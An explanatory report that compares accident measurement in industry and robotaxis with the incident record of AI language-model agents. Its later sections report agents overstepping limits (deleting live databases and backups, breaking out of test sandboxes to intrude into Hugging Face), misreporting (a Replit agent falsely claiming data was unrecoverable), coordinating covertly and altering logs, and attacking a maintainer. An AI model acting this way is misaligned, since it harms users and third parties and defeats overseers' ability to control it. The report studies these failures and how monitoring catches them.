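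Four months earlier, the crew of another Transocean rig had narrowly avoided a similar blowout in the North Sea. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but they never reached the Deepwater Horizon.

These two cases show that an injury rate can be excellent while the risk of an explosion is high and growing, and that managers may take comfort from that rate. They cannot show that low injury rates make disasters more likely, because people remember them for the contrast between the good figures and the explosion, and many sites with equally good figures have never exploded. After Texas City, the American oil industry began to count events other than injuries, such as leaks of flammable material and times when a safety system had to activate. It published the standard for these counts in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, but the standard covered refineries and chemical plants,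 not drilling.

### When small accidents do predict large ones

Data from mining support Heinrich better. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used records from more than 25,000 American establishments and found that less serious incidents at a site raised the chance of a later death there, with a stronger effect for more severe incidents. But the triangle's shape depended on how the researchers sorted incidents by severity. Yorio, in the trade magazine ISHN, calls the theory useful but complicated. A follow-up, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), found that minor incidents at a mine could predict deaths there in a later year, again with important caveats.

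Mines probably differ from refineries because their small and large accidents more often have the same cause. A rock that falls from a badly supported roof may bruise or kill a miner, depending only on luck. A cut finger in a refinery has no such connection to an overfilled tower. An earlier incident with the same tower would have been a much better predictor of the overfilling, even if nobody was hurt. A count of minor events therefore helps predict a disaster if those events could have turned into that disaster.

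### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will have disasters no matter how well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. His main example was Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open but a light made it appear closed. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

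Perrow thought no form of organisation could handle both complexity and tight coupling. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs strict procedures and central control. Adding safeguards would not solve this, because they make the system more complex.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, disagreed with Perrow after studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. These "high-reliability organisations", as the researchers called them, did dangerous work every day with very few serious accidents. Their staff trained constantly, treated small irregularities as warnings and checked one another's work. They also seemed able to combine central control with local authority, which Perrow considered impossible. On a carrier, officers normally follow a strict hierarchy,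 but during flight operations even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found far more near misses than the Berkeley view suggests, and safeguards had caused some of them. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off an alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned this into the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan thought his evidence favoured Perrow, although no weapon ever detonated by accident, which is also the result a high-reliability organisation aims for.

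Both theories are hard to refute. Perrow's supporters can say that a complex system without a disaster just hasn't had one yet, and believers in well-run organisations can say, when one they admire has a disaster, that it wasn't so well run after all. American reactors are complex and tightly coupled, yet they became much safer, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Perrow. But the Berkeley group studied organisations that had years of practice with technology they knew well, so its findings may not apply to a company that has just adopted a new kind of agent.

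### Where the old methods run out

In *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001), René Amalberti, a French physician and aviation safety researcher, argued that once a system has fewer than about one disaster per million uses, the methods that made it safe, such as adding rules and collecting incident reports, bring little further benefit. The remaining accidents arise from combinations of small deviations that nobody would have reported as dangerous. Extra rules may even do harm by leaving people with less practice in handling the unexpected.

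When accidents are rare, it is also very hard to tell whether a new safety measure works. IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025. A measure that prevented a fifth of them would reduce the yearly number from 8 to 6.4, but chance alone moves that number up or down by about three. Airlines would need roughly 12 years of data to be confident that the measure had worked.

The aviation record since 2001 contradicts the idea that risk has a fixed floor. The risk per boarding fell about fivefold between 1998–2007 and 2018–2022. Amalberti's narrower point, that the old methods eventually stop producing gains, may still be right, because airlines also changed their methods. Many now analyse the recorded data from every routine flight, and so find risky landing approaches that no pilot thought worth reporting. AI agents still fail far more often than systems at his threshold. At failure rates of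 one in a hundred or one in a thousand, finding and fixing faults in the ordinary way can still make them much more reliable.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

Gradual improvement reduced disasters where the small failures that people counted could have become large ones. Some of the small failures of AI agents are of this kind. An agent that works around an "access denied" message could cause serious damage by doing the same thing elsewhere, so a fall in such behaviour is encouraging. Invented facts and bugs in code are more like the cut fingers at Texas City. They are the easiest failures to count, but a decline in them is weak evidence about whether an agent will delete a database.

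Airlines and, later, nuclear operators also had outsiders who investigated failures and shared the lessons with competitors. AI has the beginnings of this. OpenAI published its account of the email-copying scripts even though the scripts had harmed nobody, and it has let Apollo Research and others examine its training. But both depend on the company's consent, while an airline cannot refuse a crash investigation.

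Deployed AI does not meet the condition of a stable design. A type of airliner or reactor stays in service for decades, so each repair keeps preventing failures, whereas developers replace their models within months. But models are used far more than any airline's fleet has been, so a fault that would take years to appear in aircraft may appear in a model within days, provided that it isn't very rare and that someone notices it.

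How much damage one failure can do depends on what the agent can reach. A fault in a shared model can also affect every user, just as the 737 MAX's design fault was in every plane of that model. Developers can respond much faster than aviation regulators did. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, while the MAX kept flying for more than four months after its first crash.

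## What robotaxis show

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, are probably the best-measured AI in public use. Their operators count every mile and must report even minor crashes to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. Police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities. AI agents, by contrast, have no agreed unit of use, and most of their work has no comparable human record.

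### Crashes per mile

The largest published record comes from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
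|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for error in the estimated human crash rate.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers appeared early and has changed little. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the reduction has stayed about the same as the distance grew almost fortyfold. For serious crashes, Waymo reported a 92% reduction through December 2025 and 95% through June 2026. Both percentages imply about three crashes, so Waymo seems to have had no new ones in the first half of 2026, when human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance. Some could still be added, because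 Waymo needs a police report before it classes a crash as serious.

Waymo's own researchers wrote the main studies behind these comparisons. The studies passed peer review, and Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculations. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a separate study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. That study found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars.

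A journalist's review of crash reports also supports the company's claims. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved excessive caution, such as stopping in a bad place.

### How good is the human baseline?

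Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and the miles people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by all vehicles' miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe.

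By a national estimate, police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes. Waymo corrects for this by raising the injury crash rate for human drivers by about 47%. The estimate may not fit every city, but without the correction Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes or airbag deployments, so it may understate its advantage in those categories.

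The human baseline matters more when comparing cities. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The difference between the reported reductions of 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles therefore mostly reflects different estimates for human drivers.

A sober, attentive person would be a tougher comparison than the average driver, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. They would need an injury rate less than a fifth of the average to match Waymo, which seems unlikely. Quartz (2026) reports two other objections, that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The figures also include little or no driving in snow and don't adjust for time of day.

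Some harm falls outside the comparison. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV tried to get around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's figures leave out freeways and crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. The second exclusion matches how police count vehicles, but it misses crashes between other vehicles caused by a badly placed robotaxi.

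### Not enough miles to compare deaths

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American traffic death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. The national rate covers all kinds of roads, so this estimate is rough.

Waymo has probably passed the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that figure assumed no deaths. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Having one or two deaths when three or four were likely could easily be luck. Waymo agrees that the distance is still too short to judge deaths separately, so it counts them among serious crashes.

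### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The car detected her more than five seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and relied on a safety operator, who was looking at her phone. Experiments on automation had found the same problem with human attention decades earlier.

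Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had a few percent chance of causing a death. The crash was therefore a bad sign, though a single death gives only a very rough estimate of the risk. Uber kept its self-driving cars off public roads for nine months and agreed in 2020 to hand over its self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora.

In 2023, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary running a commercial robotaxi service, published figures showing that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. Its worst accident happened later that year, on 2 October, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, which is normally sensible after a crash. The car dragged her about 20 feet,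 and she survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV called the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, saying Cruise had not shown officials the dragging. Cruise disputed this at first, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report. The company stopped driverless service nationwide within days of the suspension and never carried passengers without a driver again.

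Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) traces the end of Cruise to this accident. That is broadly right. The collision and the company's handling of it ended the service, but General Motors kept funding the project until December 2024 and also cited cost and competition when it stopped.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In September 2025, some Waymos began to stop and then drive on too early. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new software release changed how they predicted other road users' movements, and some then classified themselves as blocking a school bus and drove past it.

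The fault affected all 3,067 vehicles with the software. Waymo found the first case on 22 September, installed a fix in November and announced a formal recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In October, NHTSA had suspected from a single video that there had been earlier cases, because the cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The fix did not end the violations. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers, according to a preliminary report from federal accident investigators, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

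In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. In one Austin case, a car kept driving while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo says its cars do better than people around school buses. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company says human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year, compared with about two dozen by Waymos. But people also drive far more cars there, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per bus encountered, which the company's statement doesn't give.

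### When many cars stop at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many asked for help that a backlog formed. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 people were on duty to assist the company's entire fleet.

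A rise in requests can quickly overwhelm a team of this size. Suppose 70 assistants each answer one request a minute. They can keep up with 60 requests a minute, but if 140 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 70 cars a minute and reaches 700 after ten minutes.

City officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some cars may have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. None of these incidents would count as a crash in Waymo's safety figures.

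Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was small. Waiting for advice is usually safe for one car, but hundreds of waiting cars can block a city's streets. Waymo has since begun sending its cars more information about power cuts so they can proceed more decisively. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could also cope with an earthquake.

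A similar stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in traffic. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

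The stoppage is well documented, but its cause is less certain. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary from 凤凰网科技 that also mentions several rear-end collisions, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection to Baidu's servers, which triggered a fallback that stopped the cars where they were. The police statement didn't confirm this explanation. If it is right, the Wuhan cars had much the same weakness as the San Francisco cars, since both fleets relied on outside help that failed for many cars at once. A draft Chinese standard would require cars to handle a lost connection on their own.

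### Physical harm and permission to operate

| Event | Known physical harm | What happened to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | One death | Self-driving tests on public roads stopped for nine months |
| Cruise, 2023 | One serious injury | Driverless service ended permanently |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 | No collisions reported in the recall | Service continued during investigations |
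| Waymo power cut, 2025 | Delays to emergency services | Service paused until the next day |
| Baidu in Wuhan, 2026 | No injuries according to police; one commentary reports collisions | Service in Wuhan stopped for more than three months |

Physical harm alone doesn't explain how long these services stopped. The pedestrian in the Cruise crash suffered terrible injuries, but human drivers cause many serious injuries without losing the right to drive everywhere. The regulator also had to decide whether it could trust the company's account and whether the same software would repeat the mistake. In Wuhan, the service closed for months although police reported no injuries. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China allowed robotaxis again in July.

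An operator can therefore have a low crash rate and still face a large, sudden loss. Every car needs the same permission, so one suspension can stop the whole fleet, including cars that have never hit anyone. A suspension may prevent further accidents, but if the cars were safer than human drivers, it also sends passengers back to more dangerous ones. Avoiding that added danger is part of the case for deploying cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers.

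On 17 November 2026, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that California's DMV had ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo's safety figures cover only surface streets, so they cannot show whether the order was justified.

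## The incident record of language models and agents

Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive, so anyone can calculate their crash rate. Nobody publishes a comparable total of use for language models and agents, so their failure rate can't be calculated the same way. The public record is a list of incidents that journalists, users and companies chose to report.

### What the public databases count

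The AI Incident Database, a public index of harms and near harms from AI, had reached incident number 1,697 by 21 September 2026. That number is a poor measure of reliability, because four of the five latest entries were cases of human misuse. In two, American police officers had used licence-plate readers to track a wife or girlfriend. In the others, a Florida man had allegedly made fake sexual images of a former neighbour, and a student in Zurich had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on three small boys. Only the fifth entry was a malfunction, in which an AI note-taker wrongly added psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's medical record.

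The order of the entries doesn't match the order of the events either. The Zurich attack happened in October 2024, and one of the police cases was in the news in October 2022, but editors added both in September 2026. A month with many new entries can mean that the editors are catching up on older events.

The OECD's monitor has a different flaw in that it can class a report about incidents as an incident. Its entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* covers a news story about the number of AI incidents in July 2026. The monitor's AI-generated explanation classes the story itself as an incident, so a count of the monitor's entries would include it.

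Both databases rely heavily on news reports, which favour deaths and strange or emotional stories. An agent that deletes a small firm's files will rarely make the news.

### Incidents that users post online

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for cases of scheming on the social network X. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI system's developers or users want. They also counted related behaviour, such as open disobedience.

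The researchers collected 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI together with a sign of trouble and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that the post contained clear evidence, such as a screenshot, and that scheming or something close to it was a more likely explanation than an ordinary mistake. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

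To check the scoring, two of the researchers' own reviewers rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Opus 4.6's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77. These scores are decent for a subjective judgement, but the sample is small, and a carefully forged screenshot could still pass as real.

The study leaves out most ordinary errors because the researchers told the model to assume one when in doubt. This suits research on scheming but is a serious gap for accidents in general, since an agent that deletes a database after misreading its instructions does as much damage as one that deletes it deliberately.

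Most of the incidents were minor or had incomplete evidence. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6 and 29 scored 7. The only incident that scored 8 involved an agent that proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him. No incident scored 9. The researchers found no catastrophe, and most of the harm was small or easy to reverse.

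Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and posts complaining about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so the increase wasn't just more talk about AI. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that it could come from more people using agents or from users posting better evidence, as well as from worse AI behaviour.

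The Centre has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. According to the Hindustan Times, incidents averaged 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. June must have had about five or six a day, so the count roughly halved after March and then doubled. Models' failure rates are unlikely to change that much so quickly. Publicity about the Hugging Face intrusion may also explain some of the July increase, since it could have made users more willing to post.

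Eastern Eye (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, which the Observatory considers an underestimate because an incident is counted only if somebody notices it, recognises it as important and posts about it on X. Software developers write most of these posts. Most incidents did no significant harm, though a growing share had more serious consequences.

### METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller and describes its cases in more detail. By June 2026 it listed 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents, and two from companies on condition of anonymity. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and believes most of the publicly reported cases happened in real use.

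The catalogue rates each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and on how much it did to hide this. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. In higher tiers it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Because the tiers reflect how hard the agent was to control, a harmless cheat on a test can rank above the deletion of a customer's database.

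In 25 of the 44 incidents the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. But no agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had used it.

The number of cases per company mostly reflects what each one publishes, so a company that disclosed nothing would appear to have had no incidents. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 44 cases, 13 of them about Mythos Preview, and an OpenAI blog post supplied three. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed. METR also found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those that looked most interesting.

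### When customers lose their data

The best-known accidents in ordinary use involve coding agents that deleted data. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and got it back. If he had believed the agent, its false report could have made the loss permanent.

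In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, reported a similar loss. By his account, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent had been working on a test system when it found and used an access key with much broader permissions. The hosting company, Railway, kept the backups in the same place as the data, so one command deleted both. The newest separate copy was about three months old, but Railway later recovered the lost data.

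Shaffer Shane and colleagues found more such cases. Claude Code deleted a user's entire production system, including 2.5 years of work submitted by students. Google's coding tool Antigravity misread a request to clear a cache and wiped a whole drive that held years of photographs and client work, which the owner may never recover. An agent called OpenClaw deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop.

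These users noticed the damage quickly because the missing data was their own. The severity depended mostly on whether they had a recent, separate backup.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most serious known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models internally on ExploitGym, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they violated both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. An unreleased research model led the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

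Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The board linked the agents' failures, because when one agent found a way into a system, hundreds of others could use it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to tasks that the agents could not solve and rarely gave up on. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these. The agents that drove the intrusion also had an unusually large reasoning allowance, and some of their methods became riskier as they used more of it.

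METR and Redwood Research found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although news reports described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the answers. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had learned to produce the answers themselves. They then spent most of their effort on convincing the scorer that they had obtained the answers legitimately. OpenAI's own version of the scorer didn't check how an agent got its answer, so the intrusion could not have improved any agent's score.

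OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service; the security team investigates, and its repairs happen to erase the board |
| 8 July | After the tests resume, agents rebuild the board |
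| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity on OpenAI's own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |

OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible about nine days after the intrusion began, and nearly eight weeks after the first sign that agents were getting around their restrictions. The people who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or what it meant. In the week after the intrusion, the agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, which finally set off the alert.

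The agents had obtained credentials for many of Hugging Face's internal systems but did fairly little damage. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the hacking tests. The damage was limited partly because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, as KQED notes. The agents were also looking for something very specific. Agents with the same access and a broader goal could have done much more harm, so the limited damage here is weak evidence that the next similar intrusion would also do little.

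The outside investigation has limits too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by three people. They saw the agents' written reasoning, and they state that they noted in the report anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the account of the missed warnings in May and June comes from the company.

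In METR's catalogue, no agent had effectively tampered with its logs. A few weeks later, the agents in this intrusion worked on a large project to alter records of their actions. Investigators could still reconstruct what the agents had done, which fits METR's view that the evidence can be found if someone looks. The company began looking only after another company reported a break-in.

### Other breaches during tests

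Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which models had internet access by mistake during hacking tests. The Hindustan Times summarises them:

- An early version of Opus 4.6 got into an outside system and read a user's personal information, after its attempts to abort had failed.
- Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but reached a real one with a similar name, where it downloaded user data and deleted records.
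- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real computers installed.

In these cases, the models were taking hacking tests, and the mistaken connection put real targets within reach. The cases are therefore weaker evidence of how a model handles an ordinary office task than the deletions by coding agents are. Still, the harm was real, and Anthropic was slow to report at least one of the cases. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so the test of its early version probably took place at least five months before Anthropic disclosed it.

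Other organisations had similar trouble. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* quotes Meta's disclosure that one of its agents exploited a flaw in an outside service to enter its servers without permission. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face case. Another ITPro headline attributes incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to faulty test setups by one testing firm, Irregular. If that is right, some of these breaches had a common cause and should not be counted as independent evidence about the three companies' models.

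When UK AISI tested agents in July, it deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. Agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes one case in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to get it approved, but a human maintainer refused. When the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, it stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It found no harm outside the test.

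Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that ten in 122, or about 8%, should not be read as a product's failure rate, because the institute had removed some of the usual safeguards to see the most that the models could do. The results also don't allow a fair comparison of the two developers. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two, but one run can contain several actions, and a comparison would also need the number of runs for each model.

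The line between tests and ordinary use is not always clear. On 9 October, Anthropic described further unintended actions by its models, several of them during regular work. In one case, a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and in another, a model worked around restrictions to reach protected data. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal.

### Are incidents becoming more frequent?

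The number of incidents that reach a public list depends on three things:

reported incidents = use × incidents per use × share that someone reports

The Observatory measures only the number of reported incidents. Determining whether agents have become less reliable would also require knowing how much people used them and how readily they reported failures.

Trout and colleagues estimate that use of AI grew by about 350% a year from 2023 to 2025. The table roughly compares this growth with the Observatory's daily averages, on the assumptions that use kept growing at that rate and that the share of incidents people report stayed constant.

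| Period | Growth in reported incidents | Assumed growth in use | Change in reports per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Nov 2025 to Feb–Mar 2026 | ×4.9 | ×1.65 | ×3.0 |
| Feb–Mar to Jul–Aug 2026 | ×1.13 | ×1.85 | ×0.6 |
| Whole period | ×5.6 | ×3.05 | ×1.8 |

On these assumptions, reports per unit of use tripled over the winter, then fell by about 40%. Someone could therefore cite the first row as evidence that agents were getting worse, or the second as evidence that they were getting better.

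Even the 80% rise over the whole period may not be real. Trout and colleagues' figure covers AI use in general, while the incidents come mostly from agents, whose use has probably grown faster. If agent use grew about tenfold a year, which is quite possible, that would explain the entire increase. OpenClaw, which appears in several of the study's incidents, came out in November 2025 and became popular early in 2026. Many of its users were giving an agent access to their email and files for the first time.

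People may also have become more likely to report incidents. Posts about suspicious AI behaviour rose 1.7-fold over the winter. If that increase came entirely from a greater willingness to post, the threefold rise in the table's first row would shrink to about 1.7-fold. But some of the extra posts presumably came from extra use, which the table already includes, so also dividing by the growth in posts could correct for that use twice.

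The counts establish that the total number of reported failures has grown. The failure rate per use could still have fallen, as it has in developers' tests, or it could have risen.

### More severe, or only more visible?

The customer cases don't show a clear increase in severity. The PocketOS deletion in 2026 was worse than the Replit one because it also deleted the backups, but each involved one company's data, and both companies recovered it. Two cases are also far too few to show a trend. The growing share of serious incidents in the Observatory's records is better evidence of rising severity, though it may partly reflect which incidents people choose to post.

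Breaches during tests have become more severe. The Hugging Face intrusion involved hundreds of cooperating agents, lasted days, and hit a company that had no part in the test. No incident in METR's catalogue from the previous month was nearly as severe. One reason is that models have become better at hacking, so they can do more harm when they misbehave. Another is weaker safeguards, so the case shows what such models can do without full protection but cannot be used to estimate how often a customer's agent would do the same.

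The two settings also differ in who notices a failure. Lemkin and Crane discovered their losses quickly because their own data was gone. In the Hugging Face case, the failure harmed an outsider, and OpenAI's tests went on as usual. An operator that relied on its own users' complaints would have taken even longer to notice. Serious failures that harm third parties are therefore probably under-reported compared with database deletions.

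Greater visibility explains part of the summer's wave of disclosures. After OpenAI's announcement, other companies also reported breaches, at least one of them months old. Agents had also exceeded their limits before the public paid much attention. In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noted that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

There may be many more such cases. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state may count much smaller events than METR does. But METR's catalogue contained only three incidents from OpenAI in June, so even if only a small fraction of the 80 were serious, the public record would have missed most of the serious ones.

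A common definition would make the lists easier to compare. On 16 October, three American agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an attacker. This definition separates accidents from misuse, which the older databases mix. The Decoder reports that METR also wants companies to log such incidents systematically. To turn those logs into a failure rate, a company would also have to publish how much its agents are used, a figure it already needs to bill customers.

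## Whether small failures teach enough in time

A log of incidents makes AI safer only if developers learn from it before something worse happens. For this reason, many developers release new models in stages. They let a small group use a model, watch what goes wrong, fix it, and then widen access. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had once expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most kinds of work, to arrive in a single leap. It now expects a series of gradually stronger systems, so it thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. In July 2026, OpenAI added the practical reason that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer also needs limited, monitored use and the ability to pause a model when problems appear.

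### What the argument assumes

The case for gradual deployment has five premises:

1. Failures appear first where little is at stake.
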